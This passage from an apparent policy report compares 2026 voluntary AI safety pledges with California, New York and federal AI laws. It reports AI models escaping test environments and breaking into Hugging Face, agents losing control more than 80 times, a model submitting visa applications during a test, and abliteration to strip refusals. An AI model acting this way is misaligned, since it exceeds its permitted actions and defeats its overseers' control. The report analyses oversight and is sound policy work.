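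The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". This is weaker than the White House's wording in 2023, which described its commitments as a first step towards binding obligations. On the day of the accord, Trump said he would never stifle AI's growth and rejected calls for guardrails, and an AI bill failed in the Senate. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, joined the executives at the White House and called consensus on legislation "elusive". Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and that the companies would do more.

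Much of this fits the substitution view, which holds that pledges relieve the pressure for law. Duball calls the accord a stopgap and notes that Trump still opposes federal legislation. But on that view, pledges should appear when a bill looks likely to pass, and Duball describes Congress as deadlocked. A pledge can't do much to delay a law that wasn't going to pass anyway, though it might make the people who could end the deadlock more comfortable with it.

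### Overseers appointed, auditors still to come

Trump said on 29 September that he would soon name someone to oversee the accord, and that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump filled the first role on 4 October by choosing Clayton to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton ran the American securities regulator in Trump's first term, so he knows the auditing system that the accord resembles.

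The committee's fate is less clear. The task force has three vice-chairs, Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also be members. The task force may be the committee Trump had in mind, but its remit is much wider than the accord. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, would run a separate working group on the accord.

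On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gave it until 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civil and military uses; and "model control and accountability". Michael took charge of building a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

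That system could matter more than the accord, in which the companies did not promise to report incidents to anyone. The task force's first case was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. The task force's leaders responded by telling all AI companies that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated". They didn't say what they would do to a company that reported late, and according to the White House, participants in the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

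The accord had no deadlines for its first two months. Officials and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in full in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. The date for the board committees is less firm. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January.

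The overseers are in place, but as of early December there was no public sign that any company had appointed an auditor under the accord. OpenAI might be able to appoint METR or another of the outside organisations whose staff began working inside the company in November. The other companies have less than a month to find an auditor.

Oddly, the auditors have to be in place a month before the standards they would presumably apply, and they have no deadline for finishing. The standards are also internal, so six auditors could pass six companies on six different tests. Still, deadlines can have an effect even when nobody can enforce them. Six companies published safety frameworks in the last days before the Seoul deadline, and a similar rush to announce auditors in late December would be good evidence that the meeting had changed the companies' behavior.

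### Who checks the auditors?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. This is a good question, even though she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would profit if the government required accreditation.

Suppose a company has software that watches for models trying to leave their test environment. One auditor might confirm that the software ran every day and that staff answered every alarm. Another might spend a month trying to get a capable model past the software. Both could report that the controls were "operating as intended", the accord's phrase, but only the second auditor would have learned much about whether the controls work. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and it has reason to prefer the first audit, which is cheaper and less likely to produce bad news. Meyer and Rowan's article described a similar problem, in which organisations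 turn inspection into a ceremony.

The internal team could also prove ineffective. Duball cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI evidently employed people who could see the danger. An empowered team would have helped only if it could have delayed the tests, and the companies did not promise their teams that authority.

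Other critics object to the whole approach. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted the wisdom of putting "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of failure will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard centre on the internet and society, said reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation, and an end to the race between developers. The accord does nothing about that race, since a company can complete all four steps without slowing down.

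The accord also has defenders outside the companies. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the same university as Jia, thought it struck a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, and said companies need to innovate in safety as well as capabilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

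The best argument for the accord is probably that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier developer well. There is no established profession with agreed methods, so a legislature that made audits compulsory now would have to guess what to require. If six of the world's richest companies hire auditors this winter, some will do poor work and others will find methods worth copying. Congress could then require the methods that worked, but someone outside the companies would have to find out which those were. If only the boards see the reports, legislators will know no more in a year than they do now.

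### What the signatories promised in Paris

The Paris Declaration on AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. According to the text published by Government.nl, the leaders of nine countries signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Cohere, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, the image-generation company Black Forest Labs, the video company Synthesia and the Italian developer Domyn. A few months earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, another signatory.

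Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had signed Trump's accord but did not sign in Paris. Their reasons are unclear. They may have disliked particular clauses, or they may not have wanted to sign an international text six weeks after Trump had rejected any global scheme to govern AI. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are also American, signed in Paris despite that rejection. Neither Amazon nor any Chinese company signed either text. The American and Chinese governments did not sign in Paris.

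The developers made three fairly direct promises. They would disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks; support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators; and build "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control".

The promise about evaluators is the most heavily qualified in the declaration. Developers will support evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could refuse to admit evaluators because the risk was too small to justify it, or because it had never admitted any and refusing would be consistent with its existing practices.

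Elsewhere in the declaration, all the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". They also accept those authorities' oversight and independent evaluation, without the earlier qualifications. The two passages are hard to reconcile. Read literally, this one is the most demanding promise in the three texts, though it has no effect until an authority establishes or recognises a standard. The word "recognized" could matter a great deal. If the British government recognised the testing guidance that the AI safety institutes completed in July, OpenAI would arguably have promised to follow it, even though no British law required it to.

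The shutdown promise is more exact. It covers training and internal use as well as public release, which makes sense after a summer in which models broke out during tests. The words "within their control" exclude models that other people have downloaded, which nobody can recall. This is a large exception for Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which release downloadable models. The declaration also mentions abliteration, a way of altering a downloaded model so that it stops refusing requests, but the developers only "acknowledge the risk". They did not specify when they would use the shutdown mechanisms or who could order a shutdown.

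The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Whoever holds a result presumably decides whether it is sensitive. This is still one of the easier promises to check, because readers can see in a year whether the repository exists.

The signatories committed in general terms to sharing information about incidents and to early-warning systems. But they only recognised "the value" of strengthening existing arrangements so that companies and governments would classify incidents in the same way and report serious ones promptly. Reporting would cover cases in which a developer loses control of a model, as well as early signs of serious harm.

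The governments promised to offer secure, confidential channels through which employees could raise concerns "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". A government can open a channel quickly, but it usually needs a law to stop an employer from dismissing the person who uses it. Many of the people with the most to report work for OpenAI and Anthropic in California, and neither California nor the United States signed. The companies could have filled this gap by promising not to punish staff who spoke to a foreign government, but they only recognised the importance of reporting lines that protect internal researchers.

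### A text that names its predecessors

Most copying between AI policies has to be inferred from dates and similar wording, but the signatories in Paris named the earlier efforts they said had laid the groundwork: the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul companies' commitments, a G7 meeting on AI in Evian, the Security Council meeting of 23 September, and that month's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. They also gave the international network of safety institutes a role in making evaluations comparable. They did not mention the Bletchley Declaration or the summits in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi.

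This is direct evidence that one text built on others. It also shows that the texts of 2023 and 2024 had not lapsed entirely, since a government declaration named the Seoul commitments again after the New Delhi signatories had ignored them. But naming an earlier text does not show that anyone had examined how well it worked. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but, by METR's count, had still not published the safety framework it promised there by the end of 2025. In Paris it signed a declaration that praised those commitments without mentioning whether anyone had kept them.

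Comparing the texts shows which ideas survived:

| Subject | Earlier text | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Seoul: companies will not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risk below their thresholds | No thresholds; developers will have a way to shut models down |
| Testing | September Call: mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluation | Developers support independent evaluation "as appropriate" |
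| New institution | September Call: UN members should explore creating one | Signatories see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Incidents | Security Council: Altman and Bengio ask for common reporting | Signatories support common classification and prompt reporting, including of early warning signs |

The Paris signatories kept nearly all the Call's subjects but softened its most demanding requests, probably in part because nine companies had to accept every sentence, whereas only political leaders had signed the Call. The exception was reporting, which the Paris signatories described in more detail than the leaders had in September. OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to want common reporting, because a company that discloses an incident looks worse than a rival that keeps quiet about the same kind of incident.

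A sceptic could fairly conclude that asking companies to co-sign a text gives them a veto over it, but their signatures are also the main argument for the declaration. The leaders who signed the Call were making requests of companies that had agreed to nothing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have now put their names to a shutdown mechanism, and a journalist or a member of parliament can ask them to demonstrate it. The signatories wrote of the "urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results" but set no deadlines, so it may be some time before anyone can reasonably accuse a company of being late.

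### Did anyone sign the Dumfries House Principles?

King Charles gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity, on 17 September, before either of the other texts existed. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, lists Huang, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, people from Anthropic, and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, among those present. Confidential talks continued through the autumn, and on 4 December the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace for the publication of ten principles. British newspapers called them his "Machina Carta".

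The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, ran the talks and published the result. It had also held a preparatory discussion with Chinese participants before the Bletchley summit in 2023. The principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, for "prudence at the frontier", for humans to remain accountable, for AI to create opportunities in work and education, and for people to share its benefits and burdens fairly (Ditchley Foundation, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). The house's own notice, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), describes the approach as "human-centred and environmentally conscious".

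Reports disagree about what the companies did:

- Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) has them putting their names to the principles.
- Faisal writes that people from the companies "agreed" them, but also that there is no list of signatories.
- Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, has the principles "drawn up with" the companies, and The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) has them "developed with" the companies.

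The Ditchley Foundation is the best authority because it ran the talks. It credits people from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others, with having "contributed to" the principles, but it names no signatories. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, said the company would "welcome" the principles, which suggests that it saw them as someone else's document. On this evidence, the companies contributed to the principles but did not sign them.

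No company has publicly promised to follow the principles, so they are not quite a voluntary commitment. The Foundation says the principles are meant to help people ask the right questions when AI presents new dilemmas, and that their aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system".

The best argument for the principles, made in Thesis9, is that people could later quote them back at the companies. This has worked with other texts, such as the Seoul commitments, which British parliamentarians used to criticise Google in 2025. But Google had signed those commitments, and they were definite enough for the parliamentarians to argue that Google had broken them. A company accused of imprudence at the frontier could reply that it had only attended some meetings, or that it had been prudent.

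John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said much work remained. He said engineers would have to establish who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, keep testing and monitoring it, and be ready to intervene when something goes wrong. His short statement is more specific about safety than the Foundation's summary of the principles.

### The three texts side by side

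| | White House accord | Paris Declaration | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | President Trump and six companies | Nine governments and nine companies | None listed; at least six companies contributed |
| Obligation | Low: "morally binding", with no penalty | Low: firm verbs in places, with no penalty | None: a statement of values |
| Precision | Moderate: four definite steps, but each company sets its own standards | Uneven: fairly exact on shutdown, loose on independent evaluation | Low: broad values |
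| Delegation | Some: auditors and a task force, with no stated power to compel | Low: independent evaluators "as appropriate", and no monitor | None |
| Deadlines | None at first; 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 added later | None | None announced |

Of the three, only the accord has become more precise since its launch, though the Paris signatories have had just a few weeks to add detail and the King's guests a few days. It also has more delegation than any earlier company pledge. The White House commitments of 2023, for instance, had neither dates nor an overseer. Officials who want results from a voluntary pledge can evidently add deadlines and a meeting after its launch, without legislation.

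Several promises are new, at least among leading developers' joint pledges. The accord's new promises are an external auditor for a company's controls, a board committee to receive the auditor's reports, and controls to stop models from breaking into other systems. Canada's 2023 code had already asked some developers to commission outside audits, but Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI never signed it. The new promises in Paris were shutdown mechanisms that cover training and internal use, the public repository of test results, and the governments' channels for whistleblowers. Judging by the Foundation's description, the Dumfries House Principles contain no new promise that anyone could check.

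The accord and the declaration would be stronger together than either is alone. The companies that signed with Trump promised to hire auditors by the end of December but need not publish what the auditors find. Those that signed in Paris agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations, with no deadline. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. If an audit counts as an evaluation, which the Paris text does not settle, these two companies have promised to eventually publish some of their auditors' findings. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed only with Trump and have not made that promise.

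## American law: from company frameworks to statutes

The companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 wrote that it might make sense to turn its steps into law one day. California had already turned an older promise into law on 29 September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, but Congress has not.

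### The bill that failed first

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. In 2024 the legislature passed his tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down completely.

The technology industry lobbied hard over the bill. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writes that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of telling Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

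The objection about model size cannot fully explain Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, because he later signed SB 53, which also covers only very large models. The two bills differ more in what they require than in which models they cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after the fight over SB 1047, state legislators moved away from liability and towards transparency. Bills in California, New York and Michigan would all have made major developers publish their safety protocols.

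Newsom also convened a group of experts after the veto. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended an approach known as "trust but verify". The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and a dozen other contributors (2026), explains the approach. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. Legislators may entrench bad policy if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. A law that mainly produces evidence is supposed to ease that dilemma. The Carnegie report is friendly to the approach, and one of its contributors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group and now works at Anthropic.

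### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53, which defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

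The main duties are as follows:

- **Framework.** A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. It has to cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, protection of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company.
- **Model reports.** By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders took part.
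- **Incidents.** Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
- **Internal use.** A large developer must send the same office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks of using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
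- **Whistleblowers.** A frontier developer may not gag or punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel.

Only the attorney general can sue to enforce the framework and reporting duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large.

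SB 53's duty to publish a report by the release date would have helped resolve the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released as "experimental" weeks before publishing its safety information. The law treats making a model available to outsiders as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could still claim that an experimental release is an evaluation, but a court could now rule on that claim.

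### One promise in three texts

The promise to set danger thresholds and act on them appears in Anthropic's first framework, in the Seoul commitments and in SB 53.

| | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise or duty | Apply stricter safeguards once a model reaches a set level of capability, and pause training if they are not ready | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, and do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below them | Publish an account of how the company sets thresholds and applies safeguards, and comply with it |
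| Obligation | Low: the company could rewrite it | Low: a public promise with no penalty | High: a breach is unlawful |
| Precision | Mixed: detailed for the first levels, blank for later ones | Mixed: clear about stopping, but each company picks its thresholds | Mixed: exact about who is covered, silent on how safe a model must be |
| Delegation | Low: the company judges itself | Low: outsiders take part "if at all" | Moderate: the attorney general and courts enforce it, but nobody approves the framework |

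Obligation rose sharply and delegation rose somewhat, but SB 53 left out the most demanding part of the Seoul text, the promise to stop. No clause in the statute forbids a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

A company that writes a promise to pause into its SB 53 framework is legally required to keep that promise until the company changes the framework. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but no official has to accept the justification. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect. Even if the promise had been in its legal framework, SB 53 would have allowed the company to remove it and explain why.

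The law also creates a perverse incentive to write vague frameworks. The attorney general can penalise a company for failing to do what its framework describes, so a cautious lawyer will advise including less and wording it more loosely. The ten compulsory topics limit this a little, since a company cannot omit internal use or outside assessment, but it can address them in very few words.

Legislators wrote in the statute's findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as a best practice, and a California Senate press release on the bill stated that "SB 53 codifies these voluntary commitments". These statements are much better evidence of where the idea came from than a resemblance between two texts would be. The findings don't mention Seoul, though. The companies' own practice seems to have been the main source, and the Seoul commitments probably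 mattered mostly because they spread that practice to more companies.

### Did the law raise standards?

SB 53 mostly required Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to keep doing what they already did, since all three had published frameworks by May 2024. The legislature justified the requirement by finding that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. A company can no longer legally stop publishing a framework when its leaders or finances change, and large new developers must publish one too.

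Unlike the earlier pledges, SB 53 requires companies to report incidents to the authorities by a deadline and to tell the government regularly about the risks of models that only their own staff use. It also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

Amendments weakened the bill. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and sent risk assessments of internal models to officials in confidence instead of to the public. They also counted some kinds of incident only if they caused actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom had already vetoed one bill, so a stronger version may not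 have become law.

OpenAI's response suggests that the law raised the company's written standards. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements. It committed to placing each new model in one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, and the company had removed persuasion from it in 2025. European rules may be partly responsible for the change, since the new document serves more than one regulator.

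### Enforcement so far

The first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. According to Pho, state officials concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. Under the statute, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it is catastrophic in scale. A model's deception of its own developer can count even if it causes no harm, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk.

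The amendment that limited some incidents to actual harm therefore looks damaging, because it excluded the near misses that a regulator most needs to hear about if the aim is to gather evidence before a disaster. The 15-day deadline also has a weakness, since it starts only when the developer discovers the incident. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

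In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company had opposed the bill before it passed. Wiener, by contrast, told Mission Local that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

The next dispute was over whether a company had followed its own framework. In September the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of at least three violations of SB 53 that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had not assigned the promised tiers to the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra, which were all its major releases since May. OpenAI had assessed them under its Preparedness Framework instead. The company said that it was confident it complied with SB 53, and that the newer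 document only explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

If Forlini's account is right, this is decoupling under a statute, because OpenAI adopted one document to comply with the law and kept working from another. The omission also concerned loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's own models had just demonstrated. The attorney general can take the dispute to court, whereas under a voluntary pledge it would have ended with OpenAI's denial. However, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

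The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted, but mainly over the hacking. His office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. He also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

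California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both far older than frontier AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, SB 53 probably required OpenAI to report few or none of those cases.

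Bonta is trying in a state court to hold a company to its public assurances under general law, as the Federal Trade Commission might do over the White House accord. If he succeeds, companies may keep their promises more carefully or make fewer of them. The court has not yet tested his allegations.

### New York follows California's wording

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The New York bill was stricter in several ways. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

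Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill that December, on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and added an oversight office within its financial regulator. The law takes effect in January 2027.

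Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York followed it. Hochul made her decision before SB 53 came into force, so she could not have known whether it worked. Her decision was therefore emulation, though she had practical reasons for it. Developers prefer one set of rules to two, and MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, had suggested that similar laws in two big states might better withstand a federal attempt to override them.

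When New York copied California's law, it also copied a flaw. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states' definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm. New York officials may therefore have had no more right than California's to a report on an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which Hochul could have learned from if she had waited a year.

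Illinois has followed too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Attempts to override the states

Some federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. In June 2025 Senate Republicans wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how they rewrote it to require states to comply if they wanted federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

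Later attempts to override state laws offered federal rules in exchange. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

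Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favoured the bill, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a draft by Senate negotiators that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws.

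None of these has passed, so the state laws stand. California's legislators anticipated that Congress might act. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the state may let companies meet its incident rules by following equivalent federal ones.

### Congress on the day of the accord

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate. They called the companies' voluntary transparency a step forward but said it would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, and they asked senators not to replace strong state laws with weaker national ones.

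The AI bill that failed in the Senate on 29 September, within hours of the signing of the accord, most likely came from Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia. Belmore (2026) reported two days later, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, that a Republican objection had blocked Warner's bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, counted two AI safety bills that Republican senators stopped that month when supporters tried to fast-track them. A single objection can stop a fast-tracked bill, so these failures do not show how a majority would have voted.

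Early that morning, before Trump and the executives signed the accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between the parties had stalled. The accord therefore did not cause the deadlock.

Legislators kept proposing bills after the accord. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described a rush of new proposals before the midterm elections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three serious bills on frontier AI that were in Congress by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force.

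| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | The developer needs the government's approval | The model must meet government standards, including before internal use |
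| Distinctive feature | The least prescriptive | A full licensing system | Liability for models' unintended actions against others, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Republican backing | None formally | None | Maloy |

The SAFE AI draft is the most ambitious. It would let officials limit growth in a developer's capabilities, or in the resources it puts into new models, and require meaningful human oversight. Together, these powers could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, and several generations of models could come out in that time. Hashim and colleagues, who want strong regulation, regard the delay as the draft's biggest problem.

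The history of the FRONTIER Act suggests that bipartisan support depends on restricting state laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats behind the original July bill, which would have restricted state laws. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and no Republican has formally joined it, though Trahan is still talking to Obernolte. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto whatever they pass, and they would need many Republican votes to override him.

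Anthropic has also written a bill, which it had been circulating in Congress before Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. The Next Web reported that, under the draft, evaluators would need no licence and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That is hard to show for an unreleased model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Anthropic was asking for binding rules, which supports the stepping-stone view, but they were less strict than those legislators were considering.

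### How far the pledge carried into law

The content of the law supports the stepping-stone view. Companies wrote safety frameworks in 2023, promised at Seoul in 2024 to publish them, and became legally required to do so in 2025. California's legislators acknowledged that they were codifying voluntary commitments. This took two years, whereas the 1948 human rights declaration took eighteen to become a covenant. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI in this way, even though the political mood had turned against regulation. Legislators probably would not have agreed so quickly on a duty to publish frameworks if no company had ever written one.

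The view explains companies' behaviour less well. It implies that companies that had already accepted a practice would have little reason to resist a law requiring it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but OpenAI, which had signed the same commitments in Seoul, opposed it. OpenAI changed its position only after its own models had broken into another company's systems.

It is also unclear whether the pledges sped up the law. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and it too would have required safety plans. If Newsom had signed it, California would have had a stricter law a year sooner. There is no good evidence that he vetoed it because companies had made promises. But legislators in both California and New York ended up with laws close to what the leading companies were already doing, and dropped stricter provisions such as the outside audits in SB 1047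 and the ban on dangerous releases in the first RAISE Act. The pledges may have contributed to this outcome by giving governors a respectable alternative to the stricter bills, though lobbying could have produced the same result without them.

The three federal bills have since revived the power to stop a dangerous model, which this time they would give to the government. A summer of break-ins and warnings from insiders prompted the revival, which is closer to the substitution view's prediction that strict rules come late and after a failure. As of early December, none of the bills had passed.

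## European rules: the EU code of practice and the Council of Europe treaty

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to block a dangerous AI model since 2 August 2026 under the EU's AI Act. Each of the three federal bills before the US Congress would give the US government that power. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024, but too few countries have ratified it for it to take effect.

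### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI. It wanted to ban a few uses, impose strict rules on high-risk ones such as screening job applicants, and leave most others alone. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which fitted none of these categories because the same model can screen applicants, write poems and look for flaws in software.

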